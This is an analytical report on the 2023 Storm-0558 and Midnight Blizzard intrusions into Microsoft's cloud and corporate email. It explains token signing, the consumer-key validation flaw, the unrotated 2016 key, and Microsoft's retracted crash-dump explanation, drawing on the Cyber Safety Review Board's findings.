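# The Storm-0558 and Midnight Blizzard breaches of Microsoft, and what they show about cloud companies that host frontier AI models

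## The two breaches, the review, and how cloud logins work

In May and June 2023 a hacking group linked to the Chinese state read email belonging to 22 organisations and just over 500 individuals around the world. Microsoft, which hosted the mailboxes in its Exchange Online service, calls the group Storm-0558. The group had a secret key from one of Microsoft's own login systems, which let it forge proof that it was any user it chose, without needing a password. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the official US inquiry, names among the victims the Commerce Secretary, Gina Raimondo, the ambassador to China, R. Nicholas Burns, and Congressman Don Bacon. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone, and it could read some mailboxes for at least six weeks. Because of a flaw in how Exchange Online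 checked logins, it could have opened essentially any account on the service, though it chose to open relatively few.

Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US and UK governments identify as Russia's Foreign Intelligence Service (SVR), got into Microsoft's own corporate email a few months later. Starting in late November 2023, it tried likely passwords on a limited number of accounts until it guessed the one for an old test account. It then used that account to reach the email of Microsoft's senior leaders and of staff in the cybersecurity and legal departments. Microsoft noticed the breach on 12 January 2024. A week later, Microsoft (2024) said it had no evidence that the group had accessed customer environments, production systems, source code or AI systems. But on 8 March, Microsoft (2024) reported in an update that the group had used information from the stolen emails to enter some source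 code repositories and internal systems. The update does not mention AI systems.

Microsoft is a cloud provider, a company that rents out computing and software from its own data centres. In the Storm-0558 breach, attackers stole customers' mail because Microsoft had lost control of a key that the customers had no part in guarding. In the Midnight Blizzard breach, attackers stole Microsoft's own mail through an account in its own cloud. That breach also exposed customers, since some had emailed passwords and other secrets to Microsoft. Both groups got in through the login system, and cloud providers rely on login systems to protect much more than email. Some providers hold model weights, the numbers that make up a trained AI model, and anyone who copies the weights can run the model.

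The Cyber Safety Review Board ("the Board") was a panel of US officials and private security specialists that reviewed major cyber incidents and published findings and recommendations. The Microsoft review was its third. Twelve members took part, eight of them from federal agencies, and they gathered evidence from 20 organisations, including Microsoft. They judged that the Storm-0558 intrusion was preventable and that Microsoft's security culture was inadequate. The Midnight Blizzard breach was outside the scope of their review, but they counted it against the company as well.

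### How a cloud login works

Cloud services mostly do not check passwords themselves. They leave that to an identity provider, a system that establishes who a user or program is and issues tokens that other services accept. Microsoft's identity provider for organisations is Entra ID, which the company called Azure Active Directory until 2023. Microsoft's guide to its signing keys describes the exchange, which for an employee opening webmail runs roughly like this:

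1. The employee signs in at the identity provider with a password and, if the organisation requires multifactor authentication, a further proof such as a code from a phone.
2. The identity provider writes an access token, a short statement of who the employee is, which organisation they belong to, which service the token is for and when it expires.
3. The identity provider signs the token with its private key and sends it back.
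4. The employee's browser presents the token to the mail service.
5. The mail service looks up the matching public key, which the identity provider publishes online, and checks the signature. If the signature and the details are in order, the mailbox opens.

Entra ID signs tokens with standard algorithms such as RS256, which uses RSA key pairs. The public key is two numbers, a very large *n* and a smaller *e*. The private key adds a third number, *d*, which the identity provider keeps secret. To sign a token, the provider condenses it into a number *h* and computes *s* = *h*^*d* mod *n*. The service then computes *s*^*e* mod *n* and checks that the result is *h*. Anyone can run this check, but nobody knows a practical way to work out *d* from *n* and *e* when *n* is large enough. A valid signature therefore proves that whoever made it had the private key, but that could be someone other than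 the identity provider.

Most such tokens are bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. A thief who copies one off a laptop can use it until it expires. To limit the damage, the identity provider keeps tokens short-lived. Microsoft's documentation gives a default lifetime of 60 to 90 minutes, after which the user's program has to request another.

A stolen signing key is much worse than a stolen token or password. A password opens one account, and multifactor authentication may still keep the thief out. The owner can also change the password, and the sign-in leaves a record at the identity provider. Someone with the signing key can put any name and expiry time into a token, sign it and take it straight to the service. No sign-in happens, so there is no second factor to pass and no entry in the provider's records. Microsoft's (2023) technical analysis of Storm-0558 reports that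 the credentials the group used inside Exchange Online did not correspond to any Entra ID tokens in Microsoft's logs. The victim can do little about a forged token. The first message that Congressman Bacon noticed from Microsoft advised him to change his password, which does not stop someone with the key from forging more tokens.

A forger keeps access until services stop trusting the key. Identity providers therefore rotate their signing keys, replacing each one on a schedule so that an old or stolen key stops working. Microsoft's guide tells developers to expect a rotation at any time, including without notice in an emergency, and to have their programs check for new public keys every 24 hours. Rotation limits how long a stolen key is useful, even if nobody discovers the theft. The key that Storm-0558 used in 2023, however, dated from 2016.

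Which services an attacker can access with a stolen key depends on which ones accept its signatures. In Microsoft's cloud, each customer organisation has a tenant, a separate area within the shared service with its own users and settings. A token names its holder's tenant so that services don't mix up users from different organisations. Companies also create tenants for testing, and the account whose password Midnight Blizzard guessed belonged to one of these, where nobody had switched on multifactor authentication.

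Personal Microsoft accounts, such as those used for Hotmail or Xbox, have a separate identity system that Microsoft designed more than 20 years ago, before Entra ID. It has its own signing keys, called MSA keys after "Microsoft services account". A token signed with an MSA key should open only consumer mail. But the signature is mathematically valid, so each service has to check for itself that the key belongs to the right system. That became easier to get wrong in September 2018, when, according to Microsoft's *Results of Major Technical Investigations for Storm-0558 Key Acquisition* (2023), the company began publishing the public keys of both systems at one address for applications that serve both kinds of customer. Every key on the current list is labelled with its issuer, and services are supposed to reject a token whose issuer does not match. Exchange Online did not make that comparison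 in 2023, which let Storm-0558 use a consumer key to open government mailboxes.

Programs, like people, can be given access to data. An OAuth application is a program that an organisation registers with its identity provider (OAuth is the open standard for granting such access). It can receive its own permission to reach data without a user signing in. For example, a video-conferencing system may need access to staff mailboxes. Because no person signs in, there is no phone to send a code to. The permission can cover every mailbox in the tenant unless administrators narrow it. According to Microsoft's account of the Midnight Blizzard breach, these applications also attract intruders because they keep their access even after defenders lock the account that was first compromised. Midnight Blizzard found an old test application with high privileges in Microsoft's corporate environment and used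 it to reach the mail.

### The two groups

Storm-0558 has been active since about 2000, and since August 2024 Microsoft has called it Antique Typhoon. In July 2023 Microsoft assessed with "moderate confidence" that the group is based in China, partly because it works Monday to Friday, from eight to five China time. It usually seeks the email of diplomatic, economic and legislative bodies in the United States and Europe, and of people connected to Taiwan or to Uyghur interests. It often gets in by phishing or stealing credentials. Microsoft had seen the group show interest in stealing tokens since at least August 2021, but had not seen it forge them with a stolen key before this breach.

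According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, industry links Storm-0558 to Operation Aurora, a 2009 campaign against Google and more than two dozen other companies. Industry also links the group to the 2011 theft from the security firm RSA of the secret keys behind SecurID, a device that generated login codes for tens of millions of people. The Aurora intruders looked for the source code of login systems, the engineers who wrote it and the places where companies kept the keys to their login cookies. If these were the same people, they had been after this kind of secret for some fourteen years before they used one of Microsoft's. The link comes from Google's Threat Analysis Group, which tied "at least one entity" connected with Storm-0558 to the group behind the earlier attacks. Its strength is hard to judge from outside, because that wording could mean anything from one continuous team to a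 shared member or contractor. Microsoft's analysis mentions neither Aurora nor RSA and reports only minimal overlaps with other Chinese groups.

Attribution is firmer for Midnight Blizzard, because two governments have publicly named the SVR. Microsoft formerly called the group Nobelium, and other security firms call it APT29 or Cozy Bear. Microsoft traces the group's espionage to early 2018, while ITPro's *Microsoft says Midnight Blizzard hacker group accessed source code and internal systems* dates its rise to prominence to 2013, when samples of its MiniDuke malware began to circulate. The group targets governments, diplomats, non-governmental organisations and IT service providers. Providers are useful targets partly because their access can be used to reach their customers. At Microsoft, the group seems to have started by looking for what the company knew about it. It continued the attack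 after being discovered, and in February 2024 it increased some parts, such as password guessing, as much as tenfold over January.

### From the key's creation to April 2024

The Department of Homeland Security released the Board's report on Storm-0558 on 2 April 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cyber Safety Review Board Report Slams Microsoft Security Failures*. On the same day, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which oversees the security of civilian federal networks, sent agencies an emergency directive about Midnight Blizzard, as CISA later announced. The group had stolen emails between agencies and Microsoft, some of which contained login details. CISA's directive, *ED 24-02*, called this a "grave and unacceptable risk" and ordered the affected agencies to reset compromised credentials and work out what the stolen emails contained.

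| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Microsoft creates the MSA key that Storm-0558 later uses | Cyber Safety Review Board |
| September 2018 | Microsoft begins to publish consumer and enterprise public keys at a common address | Microsoft |
| April 2020 | Microsoft completes its purchase of Affirmed Networks, a company with an engineer whose device Storm-0558 had, Microsoft believes, already compromised | Cyber Safety Review Board |
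| March 2021 | The planned retirement date of the MSA key passes, and the key stays valid | Cyber Safety Review Board |
| 2021 | Microsoft stops replacing consumer signing keys after a major cloud outage | Cyber Safety Review Board |
| April–August 2021 | Storm-0558 breaks into Microsoft's corporate network through the engineer's account | Cyber Safety Review Board |
| 2022 | Microsoft's mail systems start to use the common address for keys | Microsoft |
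| 15 May 2023 | Earliest known use of forged tokens to read email | Microsoft |
| 16 June 2023 | The State Department reports suspicious mailbox access to Microsoft | Cyber Safety Review Board |
| 26 June 2023 | Microsoft discovers that the MSA key signed the intruders' tokens | Cyber Safety Review Board |
| 27 June–3 July 2023 | Microsoft blocks and replaces the key | Microsoft |
| 11 July 2023 | Microsoft discloses the intrusion | Microsoft |
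| 11 August 2023 | The Secretary of Homeland Security announces the Board's review | Cyber Safety Review Board |
| 6 September 2023 | Microsoft publishes a probable explanation of the key's theft | Microsoft |
| Late November 2023 | Midnight Blizzard begins guessing passwords | Microsoft |
| 12 January 2024 | Microsoft detects Midnight Blizzard | Microsoft |
| 19 January 2024 | Microsoft discloses the theft of its executives' email | Microsoft |
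| 8 March 2024 | Microsoft discloses access to source code and internal systems | Microsoft |
| 12 March 2024 | Microsoft corrects its September explanation: it has found no evidence for a central part of it | Microsoft |
| 2 April 2024 | Homeland Security releases the Board's report (dated 20 March), and CISA sends its directive to agencies | Infosecurity Magazine; CISA |

Two of the 2023 dates are uncertain. Storm-0558 may have been reading mail before 15 May. The Board heard that this starting date reflects the usual practice of keeping logs for 30 days, and 30 days before the State Department's report of 16 June is 17 May. The sources also give different dates for when Microsoft disabled the key. The Board gives 24 June, but also says Microsoft only learned on 26 June that the key was involved. Microsoft's sequence is more plausible. Microsoft says it blocked tokens signed with the key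 from Outlook's web service on 27 June, finished replacing the key on 29 June and shut off its last use, on consumer accounts, on 3 July.

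## How a consumer key opened government mailboxes

Storm-0558's key opened government mailboxes because Exchange Online did not check whether the key belonged to the right login system. The group also exploited a flaw in an interface that supplies webmail with tokens. This second flaw let the group keep its access by exchanging one token for another.

### From a forged token to a mailbox

Microsoft does not know how the group got the key. What the group did with it is better documented. Microsoft's *Analysis of Storm-0558 techniques for unauthorized email access* (2023) and the Cyber Safety Review Board between them give this sequence:

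1. On its own computers, the group wrote a token that named a victim and the victim's organisation, and signed it with the 2016 MSA key.
2. It presented the token to Outlook on the web, the browser version of Exchange mail, by the route that ordinary mail programs use. The signature matched a public key that Microsoft still published, and Outlook let the group in as the victim.
3. Outlook on the web has an interface called GetAccessTokenForResource, from which it obtains tokens for Exchange Online. The group, now logged in as the victim, asked this interface for such a token and received one.
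4. With that token, the group retrieved the victim's messages, attachments, conversations and folder details.
5. When it needed a new token, it handed the old one back to the interface and got a replacement.

The last step worked because of a flaw in GetAccessTokenForResource. Each time, it should have required a token from one of Microsoft's two identity systems, the one for organisations or the one for consumers, but it also accepted tokens that it had issued itself. An attacker who had got through once could therefore keep renewing access without using the forged token again, and the renewed tokens came from Microsoft's own service.

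The renewal flaw probably did less damage than the validation flaw. A group with a working signing key can always forge another token, so while the key worked, renewal mainly spared the group that step. But the flaw could have let the group keep its access after Microsoft blocked the key, because the renewed tokens no longer depended on the forged one. Microsoft stopped these renewals on 26 June, a day before it blocked the key's tokens in Outlook on the web. According to the Board, Microsoft also cleared cached data in other systems to invalidate every credential the group had derived from the key.

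Microsoft called the stolen key "inactive", and TechTarget's *Microsoft still investigating stolen MSA key from email attacks* pointed out that this left it unclear how anyone could still forge tokens with it. "Inactive" seems to have meant only that Microsoft's own systems were no longer supposed to sign anything with the private half of the key. The public half was still on the list that services consult when they check a signature, and a service that finds a matching public key there cannot tell that Microsoft has stopped using the private one.

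### Why enterprise mail trusted a consumer key

When consumer and organisational login systems publish their public keys in separate places, a mail service for organisations can fetch only the organisations' keys. The service then rejects any token signed with a consumer key because it has no matching public key to check the signature, so developers don't have to write a separate rule against consumer keys.

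Applications that used the common address lost that protection. Microsoft set up the address in September 2018 because customers wanted an easier way to build applications that accept both work and personal accounts. These applications received a mixed list of keys and had to work out which were valid for which accounts, a step Microsoft calls key scope validation.

Microsoft updated its documentation to explain the new step but did not update the code. Developers at Microsoft and elsewhere rarely write their own signature checks and instead call a ready-made library. Microsoft's library still checked only that the signature was mathematically valid, so an application that relied on it alone would accept any key on the mixed list for any account.

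In 2022 Microsoft moved its mail systems to the common address. The mail developers assumed the libraries did the whole check, so they did not add the missing part. The Board attributes the flaw to the libraries, which Microsoft had not adequately updated to tell the two kinds of key apart. Microsoft puts more of the blame on the mail developers' mistaken assumption. Both explanations fit the facts, but I think the libraries were the larger part of the fault.

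The developers' mistake was easy to make because a library that reports a token as valid does not indicate that a check is missing.

Microsoft suspects that Storm-0558 stole the key during an intrusion in 2021, though it has no direct evidence. If so, the key could not open enterprise mail until a year after the theft, when Microsoft changed its own mail system. Microsoft told the Board that it does not know when the group discovered that the key could now open enterprise mail. It guesses that the group did so by trial and error, and it believes that the group had studied Microsoft's technology and used test tenants to work out how to get around its security measures.

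### One forged token, checked two ways

An invented example shows what the missing step would have caught. It uses the rules in Microsoft's current guide for outside developers. Microsoft's own services may follow rules that differ in detail, but the guide requires the comparison that Exchange Online left out.

Suppose that the common list holds two public keys. Key E belongs to the identity provider for organisations, and its label allows it to vouch for any organisation's tenant. Key C belongs to the consumer system, and its label names one tenant only, the special one that contains all personal accounts. A forger has stolen the private half of key C and wants to read the mail of an official at an agency whose tenant is A. The forger writes a token with these contents:

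- **Key used:** C
- **Issuer:** the identity provider, acting for tenant A
- **Tenant:** A
- **User:** the official
- **Intended for:** the mail service
- **Expires:** in one hour

Real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, but the arithmetic works the same way with small ones. Suppose key C has the public numbers *n* = 33 and *e* = 3 and the private number *d* = 7, and the token condenses to *h* = 2. The forger computes the signature as 2^7 mod 33, which is 29. The token specifies key C, so the mail service finds C on the list and computes 29^3 mod 33. The result is 2, which matches *h*.

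A service that checks only the signature stops here and opens the official's mailbox. A service that follows the full rules makes two more comparisons:

| Check | What the service compares | Result for the forged token |
|---|---|---|
| Signature | The result of the calculation with key C, and the token's condensed value | Passes: both are 2 |
| Issuer | The tenant in the issuer field, and the tenant that the request is for | Passes: both are A |
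| Key scope | The label on key C, and the token's issuer | Fails: C may vouch only for the consumer tenant, and the token names A |

The issuer check does not stop this token, because the forger wrote both of the fields it compares and made them match. But the forger cannot change the key's label, which is on the list that Microsoft publishes.

The forger could try to get around the label by naming the consumer tenant as the token's issuer. The key scope check then passes, but if the tenant field still contains A, the issuer check fails. If the forger changes that field to match, the token describes a personal account and opens only personal mail. Claiming that key E made the signature also fails, because the service uses key E's public numbers, *n* = 55 and *e* = 3, to compute 29^3 mod 55 and gets 24 instead of 2. The signature check would have failed in the same way at a service that fetched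 only the organisations' keys, so the extra comparison was unnecessary when the key lists were separate.

### What the group took

Besides the 22 organisations, the Board counts 503 related personal accounts, at least 391 of them in the United States. Microsoft (2023) put the number of organisations at about 25 when it disclosed the intrusion on 11 July. The Board does not explain the difference.

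The stolen key was valid for personal accounts, so Storm-0558 could have read those even if Exchange Online had checked every token correctly. The key should not have worked for organisations' mailboxes. According to the Board, the intrusion would not have affected the State Department, the Commerce Department or any other enterprise customer without the validation flaw.

The group entered 13 State Department accounts. The department had identified six of them by 19 June, including those of staff supporting the Secretary of State's upcoming trip to Beijing. It then found six more, and found the last through analysis of a server the group had used. The group downloaded roughly 60,000 emails from the department. If they all came from these accounts, the average was about 4,600 per account, which suggests that the group copied mail in bulk.

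The group had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks, which fits the 43 days between 15 May and Microsoft's block on 27 June. Access to other mailboxes may have been shorter. Microsoft first told the Commerce Department that the group's access to its systems began on 21 June, but logs Microsoft provided later showed access from 6 June.

At least 11 of the 22 victim organisations were outside the United States: four foreign government bodies, three private companies and four educational institutions. The 22 also included three think tanks. In the United Kingdom, Microsoft first reported three affected accounts to the government's National Cyber Security Centre, then later found more. It eventually notified 63 prominent people there that the group had targeted or compromised them. Nobody has established how many emails the group took from British victims.

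These counts depend almost entirely on Microsoft, because only Microsoft could identify most of the victims. It could do so by looking in its logs for organisations' tokens signed with a consumer key. No Microsoft system signs tokens that way, so each such signature pointed to the intruders. Microsoft says this let its investigators see every such request across its enterprise and consumer systems. The Board adds that any use of the key after Microsoft withdrew it had to be malicious. Microsoft believes it has the exact number of people targeted.

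That confidence is reasonable for the period that the logs cover, but less so for the time before 15 May, from which Microsoft may no longer have had logs. If the group read a mailbox in April and never came back, that mailbox could be missing from the total. British investigators could not verify what Microsoft told them about earlier activity, because the victims did not have the more detailed logs.

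The numbers also don't measure how valuable the emails were. CISA said the stolen data was unclassified, as CRN's *Microsoft Cloud Breach* reported, but negotiating positions and travel plans can be valuable to a foreign government even when they aren't classified. The victims included people who ran much of the US government's relationship with China, such as Daniel Kritenbrink, the assistant secretary of state for East Asia. The group was reading their mail shortly before the Secretary of State went to Beijing, and the Board thinks this timing may partly explain the choice of targets.

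Microsoft also found no sign that the group did more than read and copy email. It thinks the group deliberately held back, weighing the information it wanted against the risk of detection, so the number of victims is a poor measure of what the key could do.

### How far the key could have reached

Wiz, a company that sells cloud security software, argued on 21 July 2023 that the key could have given access to much more than email. Its researchers did not have the key to test, so they based their argument in *Compromised Microsoft Key* on the lists of public keys that Microsoft publishes for developers. CISA also lacked the key when it tried to re-create the intrusion, and could imitate only the steps that followed the forgery.

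The researchers began by working out which key the group had stolen, and their identification is very hard to dispute. They compared the current lists with older copies in the Internet Archive and noticed that Microsoft had replaced one key between 27 June and 5 July 2023, just when it said it was replacing the stolen one. The replaced key had been on the list since at least 2016. Its certificate, a public record attached to the key, was valid from 5 April 2016 to 4 April 2021. The certificate's thumbprint, a short code that identifies it, matched the one Microsoft had published for the stolen key.

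They then asked which applications used a list with that key on it. Microsoft publishes different lists for different kinds of application, and this key was on the list for personal accounts and on the common list for applications that accept both personal and work accounts. Whether an application would have trusted a forged token therefore depended on whom it was built to serve:

| Accounts the application accepts | Would it have trusted the stolen key? |
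|---|---|
| Personal accounts only | Yes, for any personal account |
| Personal accounts and those of any organisation | Yes for personal accounts; for organisations' accounts, only if the developer had left out the key scope check |
| Those of any organisation, but no personal accounts | Only if the developer had connected it to the common list by mistake |
| Those of a single organisation | No |

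Applications that used version 1.0 of Microsoft's login protocol were also safe, because they did not rely on this key. Wiz said the applications that would have trusted the key included SharePoint, OneDrive, Teams and other companies' applications that offer a "Login with Microsoft" button.

Wiz's argument is strongest for personal accounts. Applications that accept these accounts were supposed to trust the key, so a thief needed no further flaw to get in. For organisations' accounts, Wiz had to assume that other developers had made the same mistake as Microsoft's mail team. That was a fair assumption, because if Microsoft's engineers had missed the comparison, others probably had too. Microsoft had added the comparison to the standard protocol and left each developer to implement it, and its library did not include it until July 2023. But Wiz did not identify a second application with the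 flaw.

Wiz also warned that withdrawing the key might not be enough. An intruder who had already entered an application could have used that access to create new credentials or a backdoor. Some applications also store their own copy of the public keys, and these would continue to accept tokens signed with the stolen key until they updated that copy. Customers would have had trouble telling whether they were affected, since few applications record which key signed a token.

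Some of Wiz's claims go further than its evidence. It wrote that millions of applications were potentially vulnerable, but did not explain how it reached that number. Ami Luttwak, the company's co-founder, said that such a key gives access to "almost any app – as any user", according to CRN. But in Wiz's own analysis, the key did not work on applications that serve a single organisation or those on version 1.0, and it gave access to organisations' users only where a developer had made a mistake. Microsoft now lists version 1.0 as the default for applications that serve only organisations. If that was already the default in 2023, the key did not work on many business applications.

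Microsoft disputed Wiz's claims in statements to the press but did not publish a technical rebuttal. It told CRN that Wiz had described "hypothetical attack scenarios" that Microsoft had not seen happen. A spokesperson told the Washington Post that many of the claims were "speculative and not evidence-based", but did not say which ones. That statement is hard to reconcile with Wiz's acknowledgement that Microsoft staff had worked closely with it to ensure the article was technically accurate.

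The first reply does not contradict Wiz, which had argued that the key could be used this way, not that Storm-0558 had done so. The reply is more reassuring about Microsoft's own services, where the wrong key stood out in the logs, than about other companies' applications. Those applications check tokens themselves, using a public key they have already downloaded, so a forged login may leave no trace at Microsoft. Microsoft did have some evidence that extended beyond its own services, because it was tracking the group directly and had obtained the malware the group used to sign tokens. That evidence makes a large hidden campaign against other applications less likely, but it cannot rule out a few undetected intrusions.

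When the Board reported in 2024, it accepted the main part of Wiz's argument. It found that the group could have used the key on other Microsoft cloud applications and on those of other companies. Some would have accepted the key by design because they served consumers, and others by mistake because their code did not validate tokens properly. The Board cites several sources for this finding, including its meeting with Microsoft and two that it keeps anonymous. It did not repeat the claim about millions of applications. It also noted, without disputing it, that Microsoft was confident the intrusion had affected only Exchange Online.

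After reviewing Microsoft's public statements, CISA told the Board that the company had not fully explained what else the key allowed the group to do, or whether an intruder could have reached internal servers or other keys.

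## Why the key was still valid, and what is known of its theft

The stolen key was seven years old, and Microsoft had planned to retire it in March 2021. It still worked in 2023 because Microsoft had stopped replacing its consumer keys. How Storm-0558 got the key is unknown. Microsoft suspects that the group took it during an earlier break-in, in 2021. In September 2023, Microsoft published a detailed account of how that could have happened. It had no evidence for the central event in that account, but didn't say so publicly until six months later.

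### Why nobody replaced the key

Microsoft's consumer login system originally had no automatic way to replace or switch off a signing key, so staff did both by hand. Microsoft later automated this for organisations' keys and planned to extend the technology to the consumer system, but had not done so by the time of the breach. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, staff replaced consumer keys infrequently, and stopped in 2021 after a major cloud outage linked to the manual process.

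Replacing a key can cause an outage because its public and private halves have to change in the right order. Services need the new public key before the identity provider starts signing with the new private one, and they need the old public key until the last tokens signed with the old private one have expired. A mistake at either point locks out legitimate users. The Board does not describe the 2021 outage, but engineers would have had reason to hesitate before risking a second one, since users notice an outage within minutes and an old key causes no visible trouble until someone steals it.

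Microsoft gave the Board a separate reason for keeping the 2016 key past March 2021, saying it had met unforeseen difficulties in hardening the consumer key systems. Work meant to make the keys safer therefore seems to have helped keep an old one in service. The key's certificate expired that April, but this evidently did not stop Exchange Online from accepting tokens signed with the key.

The consumer system also had no automatic alert to tell the responsible teams how old its active keys were. The Board lists this, along with the halted rotation and the unfinished automation, as a reason the key was still valid in 2023. The missing alert was probably the least important of the three. Microsoft had postponed the key's retirement for a reason, so somebody there must have known in 2021 that it was overdue. An alert might have kept people from forgetting about the key, but they would still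 have had to replace it, which they had been avoiding.

Microsoft blocked the key's tokens in Outlook on the web on 27 June 2023, about 27 months after the key's planned retirement. The Board recommends rotating keys automatically and often, for example monthly. With monthly rotation, Microsoft would have replaced the key about 27 times in those 27 months, and about 86 times between April 2016, when its certificate began, and June 2023.

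However, retiring the key on time might not have prevented the breach. Microsoft had planned to use it for about five years, and a replacement introduced in March 2021 with the same planned life would have been valid until 2026. If Storm-0558 stole the key later that spring or summer, as Microsoft suspects, it would have stolen the replacement instead.

Monthly rotation would have given much better protection. A key stolen in August 2021 would have stopped working by about September, some 20 months before the first known forged token. To read email in May 2023, the group would have needed to steal a key within the previous few weeks. An intruder who can return to where the keys are kept could still do this, but it is much harder than stealing one key and keeping it for years.

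### The 2021 break-in

Storm-0558 had been inside Microsoft's corporate network two years before it read the government emails. Microsoft traces that intrusion to an engineer at Affirmed Networks, a 5G and advanced networking company. Microsoft announced on 26 March 2020 that it was buying the company and completed the purchase on 23 April.

Microsoft believes that the group had compromised the engineer's device before the purchase. Microsoft then gave the engineer corporate credentials, which let the device connect to the company's network. The group captured a genuine authentication token and replayed it to log in as the engineer. The Board dates the resulting compromise of Microsoft's network to between April and August 2021, so it began about a year after the purchase.

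Once inside, the group opened various documents in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing service. Microsoft concluded that the group was looking specifically for information about login systems and how Microsoft manages Azure, its cloud platform. Microsoft also believes that the group obtained sensitive authentication and identity data, though the Board's report does not specify which data.

Microsoft told the Board that when it buys a company, it uses monitoring and threat intelligence tools to look for intruders "where applicable", depending on the risk and the terms of the deal, and that its auditors may examine the company afterwards. Under these conditions, a small acquisition could get only a light check. The Board says that Microsoft failed to find the compromised laptop before letting it connect, but not which checks Affirmed Networks received.

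The Board recommends that large companies check their acquisitions thoroughly, and warns that intruders may attack a smaller company between the announcement of a sale and its completion. In this case that period lasted only four weeks. Microsoft thinks the group chose the engineer for their knowledge of 5G and networking, so the group may not have been aiming at Microsoft when it compromised the device. If so, buyers also need to look for intruders who attacked the smaller company for reasons unrelated to the buyer.

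Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, acknowledged "an inadequacy" in this area when he testified to the House Committee on Homeland Security in June 2024. He said Microsoft was appointing a deputy chief information security officer to work solely on integrating the companies it acquires (Miller, *TRANSCRIPT*, 2024).

### Did the 2021 break-in lead to the key?

Microsoft thinks Storm-0558 probably stole the key during this intrusion, but has no direct evidence. It thinks so mainly because it knows of no other time the group got into its network. That reason is weak on its own, since it assumes Microsoft would have noticed any other intrusion. The documents the group looked for are better evidence, because they show it was interested in Microsoft's login systems while it was on the network, though they don't show that it found a key there.

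A key stolen by August 2021 would have given the group access to personal accounts straight away, yet the earliest known use of a forged token came 21 months later. The group may have kept the key in reserve, used it earlier in a period for which Microsoft no longer had logs in 2023, or stolen it later than Microsoft thinks.

After discovering the forged tokens, Microsoft drew up 46 hypotheses about how the group had obtained the key and assigned teams to them. One was that the group had a quantum computer powerful enough to break public-key cryptography. It could then have calculated the private key, without stealing it, from the public key that Microsoft had been publishing for years. Another was that an insider had copied the key when Microsoft created it.

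The Board reports that, for each hypothesis, the team tried to prove how the theft had happened, that it could no longer happen that way, and that Microsoft would detect it if it happened today. This was a sensible approach, because a team can close off a route without knowing whether anyone used it. But it protects Microsoft only if the real route is covered by one of the 46 hypotheses.

The teams found no sign that anyone had broken into the identity system or breached the perimeter of the signing system. They also found no evidence of a malicious insider, and Microsoft considers one unlikely. They re-examined what the group could have reached with the engineer's credentials in 2021, and Microsoft then began scanning its network for copies of the 2016 key. Nine months after the discovery, the investigation was still open. Microsoft did not have the logs needed to establish how or when the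 key was stolen, so the lack of evidence for a break-in or an insider does less to rule them out.

### The crash-dump account

Microsoft keeps its signing systems in an isolated production environment, away from the corporate network on which staff read email and browse the web. Employees who work there undergo background checks and use dedicated accounts, secure workstations and hardware devices for multifactor authentication. Microsoft's policy is to keep keys in the production environment, so an intruder on the corporate network, where Storm-0558 was in 2021, should not have been able to find one.

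On 6 September 2023, Microsoft published an explanation of how the key could have crossed from one environment to the other. It wrote that a consumer signing system had crashed in April 2021. When a program crashes, the computer can save a copy of the program's memory, called a crash dump, to help engineers find the cause. If the program was using a private key, the dump may contain it.

Microsoft's crash dumps were supposed to leave out sensitive data. The company said the key got into this one because of a race condition, a fault in which the result depends on the order in which operations finish. Its systems did not detect the key, and the dump went to a debugging environment on the corporate network, where a scan for misplaced credentials also missed the key. Storm-0558 later took over the account of an engineer who had access to that environment.

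This explanation assumes that the private key was in the signing program's ordinary memory. A hardware security module is a device that uses a key internally and is built never to release it, so if a program that relies on one crashes, the key should not be exposed. The Board recommends storing keys in isolated systems and using hardware security modules where feasible, though it accepts that traditional modules may not work at every scale.

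Microsoft presented most of the story as findings, including the key's presence in the dump, and expressed doubt only about the last step. It said it had no specific evidence that the group had copied the key, because it had not kept the relevant logs, but that copying was the most probable way the group had obtained it. The Stack, a technology news site, later observed that this wording suggested Microsoft lacked evidence only of the copying, not of the key's presence in the dump.

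Microsoft had not found a crash dump containing the key, but journalists at the time reported the leak into one as fact. Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese Hacker Steals Microsoft Signing Key, Spies on US Government* did so, and ITPro's *Microsoft reveals 2021 crash dump led to US State Department hacks* put the supposed cause in its headline.

### The correction

On 12 March 2024, Microsoft added a correction above the original text. It changed or qualified most of the explanation:

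| Microsoft in September 2023 | Microsoft in March 2024 |
|---|---|
| The technical investigation has concluded | Investigations are continuing |
| A crash dump from April 2021 contained the key | Microsoft has not found a crash dump containing the key |
| A race condition allowed the key into the dump | The race condition affected whether the dump could leave the secure environment, not whether the key could be in it |
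| Moving the dump to the corporate network was consistent with standard debugging practice | Microsoft did not prohibit such a move in the past, so it could have happened; it does now |
| Credential scanning missed the key, and Microsoft has corrected the problem | Investigations have revealed limitations in credential scanning, which Microsoft will address as it discovers them |
| Storm-0558 most probably took the key from the debugging environment through the engineer's account | This remains the leading hypothesis, with "operational errors" as the reason that the key left the secure environment |

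The most important change is that Microsoft had no dump containing the key. In September, Microsoft had said that the race condition let the key into a dump designed to leave out sensitive data. It withdrew that explanation in March and did not supply another. The original text, which is still on the page below the correction, lists a fix for the race condition.

How likely Microsoft now considers a crash dump to be is unclear. The Board reports that soon after the September post, Microsoft decided that this theory was no more probable than the others. Yet in March, Microsoft's leading hypothesis was still that the group found the key in a debugging environment. The two positions are compatible if a key could have reached that environment in ways other than a crash dump. Microsoft has not described those other ways, so outsiders cannot judge whether they are more plausible.

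The evidence for each part of the story, as it stood when the Board finished its review, was as follows:

| Claim | Status | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Storm-0558 had the private key by 15 May 2023 | Established | Microsoft's logs, and the malware that the group used to sign tokens |
| The group was in Microsoft's corporate network in 2021 | Established, on Microsoft's word | Microsoft's investigation of the engineer's account |
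| The group compromised the engineer's device before Microsoft bought Affirmed Networks | Microsoft thinks it likely | Microsoft's assessment |
| The group obtained the key as a result of the 2021 intrusion | Microsoft thinks it likely | No other known intrusion by the group; no direct evidence |
| The key left the secure environment through operational errors | Microsoft's leading hypothesis | Microsoft's past rules did not prevent it; no evidence that it happened |
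| A crash dump contained the key | No evidence | Microsoft has found no such dump |
| An insider stole the key | No evidence, and Microsoft thinks it unlikely | Microsoft's insider threat investigation |

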